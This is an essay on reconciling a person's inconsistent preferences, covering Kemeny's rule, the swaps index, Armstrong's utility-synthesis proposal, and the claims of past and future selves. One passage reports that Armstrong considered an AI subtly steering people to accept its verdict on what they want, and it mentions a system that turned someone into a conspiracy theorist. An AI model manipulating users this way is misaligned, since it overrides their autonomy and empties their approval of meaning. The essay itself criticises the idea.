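Critics of such cautious methods expected them to leave most questions open. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2017) tested this on two data sets. The first came from a laboratory experiment in which 102 students chose among plans for receiving €48 in instalments that grew, shrank, stayed the same or jumped at the end. The plans came in two sets of four, and each student chose from every possible menu within each set, making 22 choices in all. The second covered ten years of grocery shopping by 1,190 single Americans. For each month, the researchers treated a shopper's purchases in six food categories as one choice from everything she could have afforded at that month's prices.

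The preferences of 54 students and all the shoppers contained cycles. The table covers only these people.

| | Students | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked by unambiguous choice | 80% | 99.1% |
| Pairs ranked by the transitive core | 76% | 98.3% |
| Average number of best options on a menu, unambiguous choice | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| Average number of best options on a menu, transitive core | 1.38 | 1.65 |
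| People for whom unambiguous choice still has cycles | 0% | 21% |
| People for whom the transitive core still has cycles | 0% | 0% |

Both methods usually narrowed a menu to one or two options, much further than Bouacida and Martin had expected. The cycles among the shoppers arise because their choices from some menus are unknown. Despite the averages, the methods barely help some people. Unambiguous choice ranked half or fewer of the pairs for 9% of the 54 students, and the core did so for 13%.

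The grocery data probably make both methods look better than they are. When a shopper buys one month's basket although she could have afforded another month's, she is taken to prefer the first, and only the opposite choice in that other month can contradict this. Bouacida and Martin acknowledge that such data overstate how many pairs unambiguous choice ranks. The students had more chances to contradict themselves, but they still saw any two plans together on only four menus. The study also did not compare contexts that favour opposite choices. Three different rankings are enough to leave the retiring man with no unambiguous preferences.

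### Finding the closest consistent ordering

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule that always produces a ranking. It takes each possible ordering of the options and counts its disagreements with the versions, one for every version that ranks a pair the other way. The ordering with the fewest disagreements wins. For the retiring man, the counts are:

| Ordering | A and B | B and C | A and C | Total |
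|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

With three options in a cycle, Kemeny's rule overrules the narrowest majority, here the 5 to 4 majority for his daughter's town over the city, so he should stay in the city. Like Pettigrew's argument for averages, the rule is based on the idea that an aggregate should stay close to what it combines. But it minimises the number of disagreements, which gives a kind of median rather than a mean.

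The best argument for the rule is statistical. Suppose the man has one true ranking, and each context reports it with errors. If each pairwise comparison is correct with probability p, independently of the others except that every report must be a consistent ranking, the probability of getting these nine rankings is proportional to

p^(27 − d) × (1 − p)^d

where d is the number of disagreements with the true ranking. The ordering with the fewest disagreements therefore makes the evidence most probable. If p is 0.7, the nine rankings are (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 times as likely if the truth is A, B, C as they are if it is B, C, A. But if the man really does want different things on holiday, there is no true ranking to recover, and the argument gives him no reason to follow the rule.

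Even the best ordering fits poorly. It has 10 disagreements, and the best ordering can never have more than 13, because the disagreements for any ordering and its reverse always add up to 27.

Kemeny's rule shares some weaknesses with the methods it might replace. It violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It ranks the city above the daughter's town, but if the coast becomes impossible, the daughter's town beats the city by 5 to 4. Its result also depends on how someone counts the contexts. With two more holidays on the list, B, C, A has 12 disagreements and A, B, C has 14, so under the rule the man should move to the coast.

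This rule is less affected by adding similar options than the Borda count is. The city stays first if the man adds one slightly worse flat in the city or one slightly worse coastal town, though either addition broke the Borda tie. But if he adds three villages near his daughter, which every context ranks in the same order just below her town, the best ordering puts the coast first. It has 30 disagreements, against 31 for the best ordering that starts with the city.

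### From rankings to choices

People usually choose from menus without ranking everything on them. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, therefore count how many available options an ordering places above the one the person chose. These are the options that would have to change places with her choice to make it the best on the menu. The *swaps index* is the smallest possible value of

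Σ f(M, a) × (number of options on menu M that the ordering ranks above a)

where f(M, a) is the share of all observations in which she faced menu M and chose a. The ordering that achieves this minimum is the one to use for judging her welfare. If every menu has two options, each choice needs either one swap or none. The index then counts pairwise disagreements, so for the retiring man it selects the same ordering as Kemeny's rule. On longer menus it also takes account of how bad a choice was. Choosing the second-best of ten options needs one swap, and choosing the worst needs nine.

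This method can reverse an unambiguous choice. In an example adapted from Apesteguia and Ballester, someone chooses lunch twenty times. She chooses soup over salad nine times, salad over pie nine times, pie over soup once, and salad once when all three are available. She never chooses soup when pie is available, so she unambiguously chooses pie over soup. But the ordering soup, salad, pie needs only two swaps across the twenty lunches, and every other ordering needs at least nine. The swaps index therefore ranks soup above pie, because the eighteen choices that compare them indirectly, through salad, outweigh the only two made when both were available.

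Whether that is reasonable depends on why the choices conflict. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the index recovers a person's true ordering if, for any two options, she chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one across the menus containing both, and strictly more often if she has ever chosen between just those two. This is because any other ordering has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them can't increase the number of swaps, and repeating this eventually produces the true ordering. The condition holds in several standard models of error, including those in which people misjudge utilities at random or accidentally pick the wrong option. It can fail when people overlook good options, since someone may rarely choose the best dish if it is at the bottom of a long menu.

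*Choice and individual welfare* takes a different route to a complete ranking. In this paper, Chambers and Hayashi (2008) require that if two sets of data each support x over y, any mixture of the two does so as well. With some further conditions, this leads to a rule that scores each option by how often the person chooses it, multiplying the frequency in each situation by a weight. If each pair of options has the same weight, the retiring man's scores are

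A = 6/9 + 4/9 = 10/9

B = 3/9 + 7/9 = 10/9

C = 2/9 + 5/9 = 7/9

These are his Borda scores divided by nine, so the city and the coast tie again. If his choices from the full menu also have some weight, the city wins, because he ranks it first in four contexts and the coast first in three. Chambers and Hayashi openly require a "prior view" of how much each situation matters. The swaps index also depends on such a view, though less openly, because it weights each situation by its frequency.

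### Revising preferences in the light of higher-order ones

A person can also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to care less about status. If she uses them to settle a conflict, she may end up far from both her past choices and the closest consistent ordering.

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set out a detailed proposal of this kind. He wanted to construct a single utility function for one person at one time, which an AI system could then serve. His procedure has five main steps:

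1. Collect the person's *partial preferences*. Each compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, and has a weight that records its intensity. Armstrong looks for these in people's mental models, because behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Short hypothetical questions can elicit them, but long ones might create new preferences.
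2. Group similar partial preferences and extend them to unfamiliar situations. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
3. Put the groups on a common scale and add them up according to their weights.
4. Use meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Each may refer only to levels below its own, which prevents circles.
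5. Apply the person's views about the procedure itself, such as a wish for simple principles, and produce one utility function.

Suppose a woman must decide whether to keep a bonus or give it away. Her preferences for comfort favour keeping it, with a weight of 5, and her generous preferences favour giving it away, with a weight of 3. She also wants to be more generous. If this wish doubles the weight of her generous preferences, giving wins by 6 to 5, but if it raises their weight by only half, keeping wins by 5 to 4.5. Armstrong left many such details open and hoped that they wouldn't matter much.

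The procedure is still a weighted sum, so it needs a common scale as much as Pettigrew's does. It adds a source for the weights. But meta-preferences may not help someone like Pettigrew's Giang, who wishes he cared more about frivolity. If frivolity starts with a weight of zero, multiplying that weight leaves it at zero, so his wish would have an effect only if the procedure could also add weight.

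*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”*, an essay from the same year, compares the proposal to early attempts at image recognition, which relied on hand-designed features and lost out to larger models with more computing power. The essay also argues that people's views on how to reason about their own values are unreliable, and that they often say things that "would be disastrous if implemented", so extra layers of meta-preference would make the result worse. Another difficulty is extending everyday preferences to strange cases. Someone may value happy experiences without knowing how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system has them. Armstrong agreed that the machine learning of the time couldn't solve this.

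He also admitted that people might reject the result simply because a machine had told them what they really want. He suggested involving them in the construction, and considered letting the system subtly steer them towards accepting it. Such steering would make their approval worthless as evidence, as Bob's was after a system had turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

Bernheim and Rangel raise a more basic problem for any attempt to let a person settle her own conflicts. Suppose someone chooses cake at a party, although the day before she would have chosen fruit. One could ask her to decide which choice should count. But she must answer before the party, at the same distance from the cake as when she would have chosen fruit, so her answer can't show whether distance improves her judgement. One could then ask whether she trusts that answer, but one could ask the same about each further answer,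 and the answers at different levels may conflict.

### Limiting conflict between layers

Kanwal and Tran use a person's higher-order commitments more modestly. They don't merge her wants, goals, identity and values into one utility function, but cap the conflict between them to protect *inner coherence*, the degree to which these layers support each other. The cap applies to the total over time:

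D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

Here Dₜ is the disagreement between her layers at time t, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and ε is the most conflict the designers will allow. If the layers are rankings, Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring disagreement with Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in opposite orders. Kemeny's rule also counts such reversals, but it compares each version with a proposed ordering, while inner coherence compares the layers with each other.

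Suppose a woman's short-term wants favour staying in bed, while her goals, identity and values all favour going for a run. Her wants disagree with each of the other three layers about one pair of options, for a total of 3. A system could reduce this total to zero by helping her to enjoy running, or by persuading her to give up her goals, her self-image as an active person and her belief in the value of health. Kanwal and Tran clearly intend the former. In their example, someone works to support a family until the work starts to damage family life, and they suggest changing the working goal, not the commitment to the family. But the formula does not favour the deeper layer, so the preference for it has to come from outside the formula.

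Under the cap, a lasting tension also counts as worse than a short crisis. With a discount factor of 0.9, a disagreement of 3 that lasts two periods adds up to 3 + 2.7 = 5.7, while a permanent disagreement of 1 approaches a total of 10. A limit of 6 would allow the crisis but not the mild, permanent tension between work and family that many people regard as part of caring about both.

### Consistency as a standard

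A compulsion can be more consistent than a considered value. Imagine a man who can't leave home without checking the lock twenty times. He puts checking first in all nine of his contexts, so he unambiguously chooses it over both his family and his work. He has thought about family and work, but he ranks family higher in five contexts and work higher in four. Kemeny's ordering also puts checking first, and it disagrees with his rankings only in the four contexts where he puts work above family. If consistency were a sign of what he really wants, checking the lock would be his clearest desire.

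Bernheim and Rangel's work on addiction addresses some cases of this kind. They argue that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so analysts should disregard choices people make in the presence of those cues. This may be right, but the reason for disregarding those choices comes from neuroscience, not consistency. Armstrong's procedure deals with the compulsion more directly if the man wishes he were free of it, because that wish lowers the compulsion's weight, but it would not help a man who was proud of his caution.

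The order in which preferences are accepted can also determine the result. Suppose the retiring man accepts his majority preferences one at a time and rejects any that would complete a cycle. If he begins with A over B and then B over C, he must reject C over A, and he stays in the city. If he begins with B over C and then C over A, he moves to the coast, and if he begins with C over A and then A over B, he joins his daughter. All three rankings are consistent. Kemeny's rule avoids this dependence on order by using every preference at once, but its result still depends on which contexts are listed.

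Bernheim and Rangel found a less obvious example in their own framework. They considered a person with present bias who divides her money over a lifetime. To make the data more coherent, they counted only choices in which she commits to a complete plan at a single date. The only plans that then survive their test are the ones her first self likes best, so the rule makes the first self a dictator even though it seems to respect every self's choices. This happens because two plans that differ in the first period are both available only at the start, and only the first self ever chooses between them. Later selves may disagree, but they never make a choice that could show it.

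An analyst can also get consistency by considering fewer choices. Bernheim and Rangel point out that every choice is consistent taken by itself, and they have no general test for when an analyst has narrowed the view too far. They also do not think it is safe to trust the most common pattern, because analysts can define as many contexts as they like, and a rare context may be the one in which the person finally understands her options.

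Even complete consistency doesn't show that what a person wants is worth wanting. A cruel man may be cruel in every mood and approve of his cruelty on reflection. Armstrong accepted that such a man's utility function would be cruel too, since the procedure corrects factual errors but not bad values. He thought that most people's strong general preferences, such as a preference against killing everyone, would prevent a disastrous result. That is a reason for confidence in people who have such preferences, but it depends on what they want rather than on how consistent they are.

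Defenders can reply that coherence was never meant to show which preferences are better. Bernheim and Rangel want a standard that respects people's choices, and suggest that choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices. A person also needs some consistency to act at all, since a cycle in her preferences leaves her without a best option. Both points are fair, but they support removing contradictions only where a decision requires it. They don't show that the more coherent of two sets of preferences is the better guide.

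The consistent ordering closest to a person's choices is sometimes a worse one. Suppose a woman grew up with a prejudice and has recently begun to doubt it. Most of her past choices express the prejudice, and a few recent ones go against it. The closest consistent ordering restores the prejudice in full, because that overrides the fewest choices. The unambiguous relation at least leaves options unranked where her choices conflict. Her meta-preferences might support the doubts, but they might also be a product of her upbringing.

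## Past, present and future selves: whose preferences count now?

The woman has begun to doubt her prejudice, but the earlier selves who held it outnumber her present self. A coherence-maximising rule counts their choices whether or not past selves still have a claim on her.

A person's past, present or future self can affect a decision in four ways. Pettigrew describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. If his ninety-year-old self has standing, Erik must include its preferences in his decision, and its weight determines how much difference they make. If it has a veto, its objection rules out the trip however keen his other selves are. If it has no standing, weight or veto, its preferences can still serve as evidence. For example, if Erik only wants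 his £50 to buy him some pleasure, his later dislike of rollercoasters is evidence that the trip probably won't provide it, so his present wishes are enough to make him refuse.

When Erik knows exactly what he will want at ninety and doesn't care, that future preference still counts in his decision if it has standing, but not if it was only evidence.

Some economists treat every apparent change of taste as evidence of an underlying preference that has stayed the same. A woman who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, doubts that this explanation works for larger changes. If someone who valued his friends and his voluntary work comes to value raising an adopted child above both, it is hard to say which underlying preference stayed the same.

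### The present self alone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit set out the *present-aim theory*, on which a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve her present aims. He argued for it by attacking the more familiar view that everyone should pursue her own lifelong interest. Supporters of that view think it matters a great deal whose pleasure is at stake, but not when it comes. Yet if a woman can ask why she should give up her own pleasure for someone else's, she can also ask why she should give up what she wants now for what she will want later. Parfit thought that if reasons depend on who is acting, they should also depend on when she acts.

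Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The simplest version of the theory, which counts only his present aims, has the awkward consequence that he is making no mistake. Parfit therefore preferred a version on which some aims are irrational.

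Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives a more general reason for looking only at the present. He thinks that what you ought to think now doesn't depend directly on what you think at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. He compares a physicist who switches between theories of quantum mechanics three times in one day, without new evidence, with a conference at which a dozen experts each defend a different theory. Most people would call only the physicist irrational, and would say that a person must agree with herself over time in a way that she needn't agree with others. Hedden thinks the difference is that the experts have different evidence.

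One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that destroys a woman in New York and makes exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we can work out what the copy in Los Angeles ought to believe from her present evidence, without settling who she is. His other argument is that being rational means thinking sensibly from your own perspective, which is your present state of mind. The past matters only through what it has left in that state of mind, such as memories. In *Using reason, again and again*, a profile of Hedden, Dizikes (2026) puts his view as "all that matters is the present".

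Hedden's paper is about belief, but he extended the view to preferences in a 2015 book, which Lenman reviews in *Reasons without Humans* (2017). On this account, nobody has a duty to keep their preferences stable. Suppose Parfit's Russian nobleman gives money to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative ones in old age, and the gifts cancel out, so he might as well have kept his money. Hedden thinks that each gift was rational and that the standards of rationality don't apply to the sequence. Stable intentions, like a good memory, are useful, but rationality doesn't require them.

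Many people will find this hard to accept. Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, describes someone who trades a banana for an apple and then trades back, ending up worse off. That seems irrational, though it is hard to find a moment when he broke a rule. Podgorski (2016) objects that reasoning takes time, and that we can judge whether someone has reasoned well. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, replies that there may be rules for such processes, but that they derive from more basic rules about single moments.

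Even if Hedden is right, it doesn't follow that the present self's preferences should decide everything. He also argues in his book that the only rational set of preferences between complete possible worlds ranks them by how good they really are. If someone's present preferences differ from that ranking, she should change them, so they have no special authority. And if her future selves are on the same footing as other people, she may ignore them only if she may ignore other people too. Lenman objects that nobody has preferences between complete worlds. He also thinks someone who wants the world to be as good as possible over the long term has no reason to treat single moments as basic.

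Temptation is a better test of the rule that only present preferences count. Pettigrew imagines wanting to check social media for five minutes at one o'clock, but knowing that once he logs on, he will want to stay for thirty. After he logs off, his original preferences will return. The numbers here are invented and on a common scale.

| | Five minutes online | Thirty minutes online | Staying off |
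|---|---|---|---|
| At 1.00 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| At 1.05, if he has logged on | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| At 1.31 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

If he always acts on his present preferences without looking ahead, he logs on, stays for thirty minutes and gets what he wanted least both before and after. If he looks ahead, he stays off, which he rates at 6. He can get the 10, for five minutes online, only if something stops him from acting on his 1.05 preferences. He would get it if the three selves' scores were averaged equally, because at 1.05 logging off after five minutes averages 8.7 and staying for thirty averages 4.7. He would still log off at 1.05 if that self had up to two thirds of the weight and the other two shared the rest equally.

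This counts against the rule only if his preferences really change. Pettigrew himself thinks that temptation usually interferes with a person's actions without changing his values. If so, the man at 1.05 still values five minutes most, and someone who wants him to follow his present values can tell him to log off.

Pettigrew's other objection concerns power. Suppose a kidnapper holds a group of people and lets them take turns making decisions for everyone. Pettigrew thinks each captive should take account of the others' preferences on her turn, whether or not she ought to share them. A present self has the same kind of power over later selves, and has it only because it comes first. A present self that counts only its own wishes is like a captive who ignores the others on her turn.

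A defender of the present-aim theory can accept that the captives have this duty but say that it is a moral one. The theory is about what is rational, and a selfish captive may be perfectly rational. Pettigrew nearly concedes this when he describes the few constraints he finds on the weights as more moral than rational. His comparison shows at most that someone who serves only her present self wrongs her later selves.

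### Equal concern for every self

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick held that we have no reason to care about one moment more than another merely because it comes first. This is *temporal neutrality*, equal concern for all parts of one's life. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a man who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning now, even if he has no present wish to learn. Nagel thought that someone who denies this fails to see the present as just one time among others in his life.

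These arguments work best when a person's selves agree about what is good. A toothache at seventy is as bad as one at forty, so the date seems irrelevant. But Aneri's selves disagree about whether a life of conformity is worth having, and being neutral about when a good comes doesn't determine which self's idea of the good to use.

One could extend neutrality to the selves' values by giving each self equal weight. Viganò (2023) explains in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* that the philosopher David Brink instead compares the values themselves. On his view, a person should act on her later values if they are better than her present ones, and on her present values if the later ones are worse. Viganò objects that she knows little about her future values when she has to decide, and that Brink's approach can require her to act on reasons she doesn't yet recognise.

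Others ask what the selves would agree to if none of them knew which self she was. Adam Cureton uses this device for people who suddenly lose the values they lived by, such as after a severe disability. He thinks they would choose the life plan with the highest weighted average, as long as it gave every self a basic minimum. Suppose one plan gives two selves 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 5. The first has the higher average, 5.5, but a minimum of 2 would rule it out. Donald Bruckner starts from a similar agreement but reaches a different rule, which is to minimize the greatest possible regret. So the device doesn't lead to a single rule, and it requires people to forget the values they usually decide with.

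Pettigrew objects to equal weights mainly because they alienate a person from her own decisions. He shares few memories, beliefs or values with the man he will be in fifty years, and if that man's wishes counted as much as his own, the verdict would seem to come from a stranger. Philosophers make the same objection to utilitarianism, which asks people to give a stranger's interests as much weight as their own. A utilitarian can reply that morality is supposed to take us beyond our own point of view. Pettigrew thinks this reply isn't available in decision theory, which is meant to advise the person who must act. Sidgwick and Nagel would deny that this person is only her present self, but only her present self can carry out the advice, and she may see no reason to.

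He also argues that equal weights make it too easy to give in. Suppose an activist has one past, one present and one future self. If she campaigns against an unjust regime, things improve a little and all three selves rate the result at 6. If she learns to like the regime instead, her past and present selves rate the unreformed society at 4 and her future self rates it at k. An equal average favours learning to like it whenever k is more than 10. She could refuse to count a self who enjoys injustice, but she would then be judging that self by its values rather than its place in time.

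### Abandoned ambitions

When Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and this desire wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. The philosopher R. M. Hare similarly asked whether his boyhood wish to drive trains should count at all if someone offered him the job just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature.

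Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. This claim denies past selves any weight in any decision, so a single counterexample would refute it. The case of Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed, seems to be one. Many people feel that he shouldn't send for the priest, and his past values would explain why.

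Brandt replied that Bill can ignore his present desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew points out that if Bill ignores both his past and his present values, he has nothing left to decide with. Pettigrew's own explanation is that the frightened Bill still holds his old values, so there is no need to appeal to his past self. He supports this with the case of Brenda, an atheist who is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to Rome that she finds God. On the way home she has a car accident, and as she lies dying she asks for a priest. Hardly anyone would say that her decades of atheism count against her request. The two cases therefore provide little evidence that past preferences count in their own right.

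Pettigrew's case for past selves rests on gratitude. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours to pay for her daughter's schooling, and later gave up painting and walking to teach Roshni. She hoped that Roshni would go to university but never said so, and has now died. Roshni slightly prefers not to go. Pettigrew thinks she may let her grandmother's hopes tip the balance, and goes on to argue that people sometimes have a duty to do this. He calls the general rule the *Beneficiary Principle*. Applied to one person's selves, the argument has four premises:

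1. Someone who has justly benefited from another's sacrifice should give some weight to that person's preferences.
2. This remains true when the other no longer exists, because we can benefit the dead by bringing about what they valued.
3. A person's past selves stand to her present self much as other people do.
4. Some of those past selves made sacrifices from which she justly benefits.

Blandine, the former musician, often stayed in to study when her friends went out, which helped her win her place to study physics. Pettigrew concludes that she owes something to the selves who wanted to join a band, so she should give them some weight.

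The first premise resembles a principle of fairness that H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls used to explain why people should pay taxes for services they never asked for. Robert Nozick objected that nobody may throw books into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist without anyone having the right to enforce it. But he sees another problem, which is that most duties we never agreed to, such as saving a drowning child, require us to do what we ought to want to do anyway, and there is no reason Blandine ought to want to play in a band.

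He therefore returns to the captives, who should consider preferences they needn't share. The comparison helps less here than it did for future selves, because a captive whose turn is over still has to live with the others' decisions, whereas Blandine's past selves won't have to live with hers.

The principle could also encourage a kind of blackmail, in which someone does favours to put others in his debt. Pettigrew excludes this by counting an act as a sacrifice only if it leaves the person worse off, he expects no repayment, and getting what he intended would not have repaid him. Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice if she taught Roshni so that Roshni could choose freely. If she did it so that Roshni would go to university, she was making an investment, and Roshni owes her nothing.

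This definition threatens the fourth premise. The young Blandine who practised her instruments to join a band was also investing, so by Pettigrew's definition she has no claim. He suggests that Blandine's past selves may have studied to put her in a strong position to choose. But selves who wanted to leave the choice open have little to complain about if she chooses physics.

Others would reject the third premise because Roshni's grandmother held on to her hopes until she died, whereas Blandine gave up her ambition. Pettigrew replies that each earlier Blandine kept her values for as long as she existed, and only the woman made up of all these selves abandoned them. Bykvist counts past preferences only if the present self still shares them, so they carry no weight of their own. Viganò thinks making someone carry on with a project she no longer cares about restricts her freedom to live by her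 own principles. Dale Dorsey goes further than Pettigrew. He thinks finishing an abandoned project benefits the past self who valued it, so prudence can require it if the past self gains more than the present self loses.

Even if the argument succeeds, it may not change many decisions. Suppose Blandine now rates the band at 2 and physics at 8, while her past self rated the band at 9 and physics at 3. The band wins only if her past self gets more than half the weight. Pettigrew thinks the minimum weight rises with the size of the sacrifice, but a few missed evenings at the bowling alley can hardly justify giving her past self even half. Roshni's grandmother makes a difference because Roshni had almost no preference herself.

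### Discounting by connectedness

Most people prefer to have a good thing sooner rather than later. The risk of dying before they can enjoy it explains only a little of this impatience. If Pettigrew prefers one block of chocolate today to two next week, and each extra block is worth the same to him, the risk of death could explain his preference only if he thought he had at least a 50% chance of dying within the week.

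Parfit offers a better justification. He defines *connectedness* as the direct psychological links between two times in a life, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. These links come in degrees and usually weaken over time. If someone cares about her future selves because of these links, she can reasonably care less about distant selves than near ones. She then discounts later goods because a less closely connected self will enjoy them, not because of the date itself.

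Let c(t) be the share of a woman's present links that will still hold in t years, and let u(t) be the utility she will get in year t. A plan is then worth the sum of c(t) × u(t) over all the years. Suppose half of her links fade quickly, with a fifth surviving each year, and half fade slowly, with nine tenths surviving:

c(t) = ½ × 0.2ᵗ + ½ × 0.9ᵗ

| Years from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
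| Connectedness | 1 | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.174 | 0.157 |

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that people who discount in this way can be exploited. The woman prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 in a year, since 15 × 0.55 is 8.25. But she prefers 15 in eleven years to 10 in ten, since they are worth about 2.35 and 1.74 to her now. Suppose she is due to receive 10 in year ten. Today she will pay a small fee to exchange it for 15 in year eleven. In year ten, if she still discounts in the same way, she will pay another fee to change back, leaving her with the original 10 minus two fees. The formula averages two constant discount rates, so it produces the same reversals as the patient and impatient selves in Jackson and Yariv's example.

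Ahmed's argument assumes that a rational person discounts in the same way at every date. Pettigrew denies this, because connectedness doesn't fade at the same speed every day. A woman may forget an ordinary day by the next morning but always remember the day her first child was born. He accepts, though, that a person whose days are all much alike would discount in the same way each time, and that someone could exploit her.

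His main reply is that being exploitable isn't the same as being irrational. Suppose a man's friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning the man pays a little to get *Hamilton*, and in the afternoon he changes his mind and pays to switch to *In the Heights*, which he could have had for nothing. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved his money. But if his friend had offered him a choice only in the morning, that steady preference would have led him to choose the show he actually liked less that morning. Judged by what he wants at the time, no other set of preferences would serve him better under every offer his friend might make.

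Pettigrew contrasts this with inconsistent probabilities, which can also lead people into bets that lose money whatever happens. Some consistent set of probabilities would provably do better on average across all the bets a person might face. But the proof uses a single utility function to evaluate every result, and a person whose preferences change doesn't have one.

This is a good defence of changing one's mind, but the two fees are still a waste. Both the morning self and the afternoon self would rather get the second ticket free than pay twice for it. A man who foresees the second offer has a good reason to refuse the first, and so does the woman with her 10 units.

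Discounting may also permit too much neglect of our future selves. With the formula above, a thirty-year-old smoker would count an illness at fifty as only 6% as bad as the same illness today. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit accepted that such neglect might not be irrational but argued that it could be morally wrong. He argued that we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

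Viganò avoids discounting by giving future selves something like a veto. The present self may pursue her own aims, but she mustn't destroy what any later self would need regardless of her values, including health, education, an income and basic freedoms. A young athlete can train to be a professional as long as she also gets an education. Viganò thinks the distance in time makes no difference, just as infecting someone with a deadly virus violates her right to life even if it takes fifteen years to kill her. The rule doesn't require a common scale or a forecast of a person's later values, but it can't rank two options that both leave these necessities intact.

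### Fernando's pension

Fernando now wants to sign an agreement that irrevocably commits a tenth of his pension to charity, but when he retires he will want his children to have the money. His preference will change whether or not he signs, so the case avoids the difficulties that arise when a choice affects what the person later prefers. Suppose retirement is twenty years away and his past self agreed with his present one.

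| | Sign | Don't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 8 | 4 |
| Present self | 8 | 4 |
| Retired self | 2 | 9 |

The next table applies four sets of weights to these ratings. The weight of one fifth for his past self is an arbitrary example of what a debt of gratitude might require, and the weights in the last row come from the connectedness formula.

| | Past weight | Present weight | Retired weight | Sign | Don't sign |
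|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present self only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| All selves equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Past self owed a fifth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Retired self discounted | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.6 | 4.3 |

If only his present self counts, Fernando should sign the agreement. But if he could decide again at retirement, then by the same rule he should keep the money for his children. The agreement prevents him from doing so, which means that only the self who chooses first has a say.

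Equal weights also narrowly favour signing, but the result depends on how he divides his life. If he counts forty working years and twenty-five years of retirement as separate selves, not signing scores 5.9 and signing scores 5.7.

If his present and retired selves have equal weight, his past self tips the decision towards signing only if it has more than 3/11 of the total. The Beneficiary Principle could matter more later. If Fernando doesn't sign, his retired self will live on money that earlier selves saved, and those selves wanted a tenth of it to go to charity. By Pettigrew's definition, they made a sacrifice only if they weren't saving in order to get what they wanted. Even if they did make a sacrifice, the retired Fernando ought to donate that tenth only if he gives them more than 7/11 of the weight.

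Discounting by connectedness clearly favours signing, and so does Pettigrew's rule. Viganò's rule seems to permit it, since Fernando will still have nine tenths of his income. Pettigrew would also give the retired self less weight because its values are so different. But then a later self loses influence because it disagrees, which brings Pettigrew's rule close to counting only the present self.

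Suppose Fernando's values came in the opposite order. He now cares most about his children and will care more about charity when he retires, and the agreement would reserve the money for his children. With the same numbers, he should sign under both the present-self rule and discounting, so charity gets nothing. Anyone who thought he should sign the original agreement because charity is the better use of the money therefore can't rely on either rule. Brink's approach would favour charity in both cases if generosity to strangers is the better value, but Fernando would first have to decide whether it is.

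## Reflective, informed and binding preferences: do some contexts outrank others?

The rules applied to Fernando sort his preferences by date. But suppose that at a charity dinner, after a moving speech and most of a bottle of wine, he decided to give away a tenth of his pension. Many people would distrust that decision regardless of its date, and would give more weight to one he made at his desk with the figures in front of him. They think some contexts produce better preferences than others.

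Comparing contexts requires separating the context of a choice from its outcome. Bernheim and Rangel ask whether a condition affects only what a person will experience or also how she chooses. She will experience a car's colour even if someone else picks the car for her, so colour is part of the outcome. The order in which a salesman lists the cars matters only to whoever is choosing, so it is part of the context.

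Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment that separated outcome from context. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later, and the researchers varied the times of choosing and delivery separately. Hunger at delivery is part of the outcome, because it changes what eating the snack is like. Hunger at the time of choosing is context. For a given delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Being hungry today seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week. But as Infante and colleagues point out, we can't tell from this whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the better choice.

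### Tests for better preferences

One familiar test is to consider what a person would want if she had full information. It works well for household energy, where competing suppliers sell the same product under tariffs so complicated that many customers fail to find the cheapest. Hardly anyone doubts that an informed customer would rather pay less for the same electricity.

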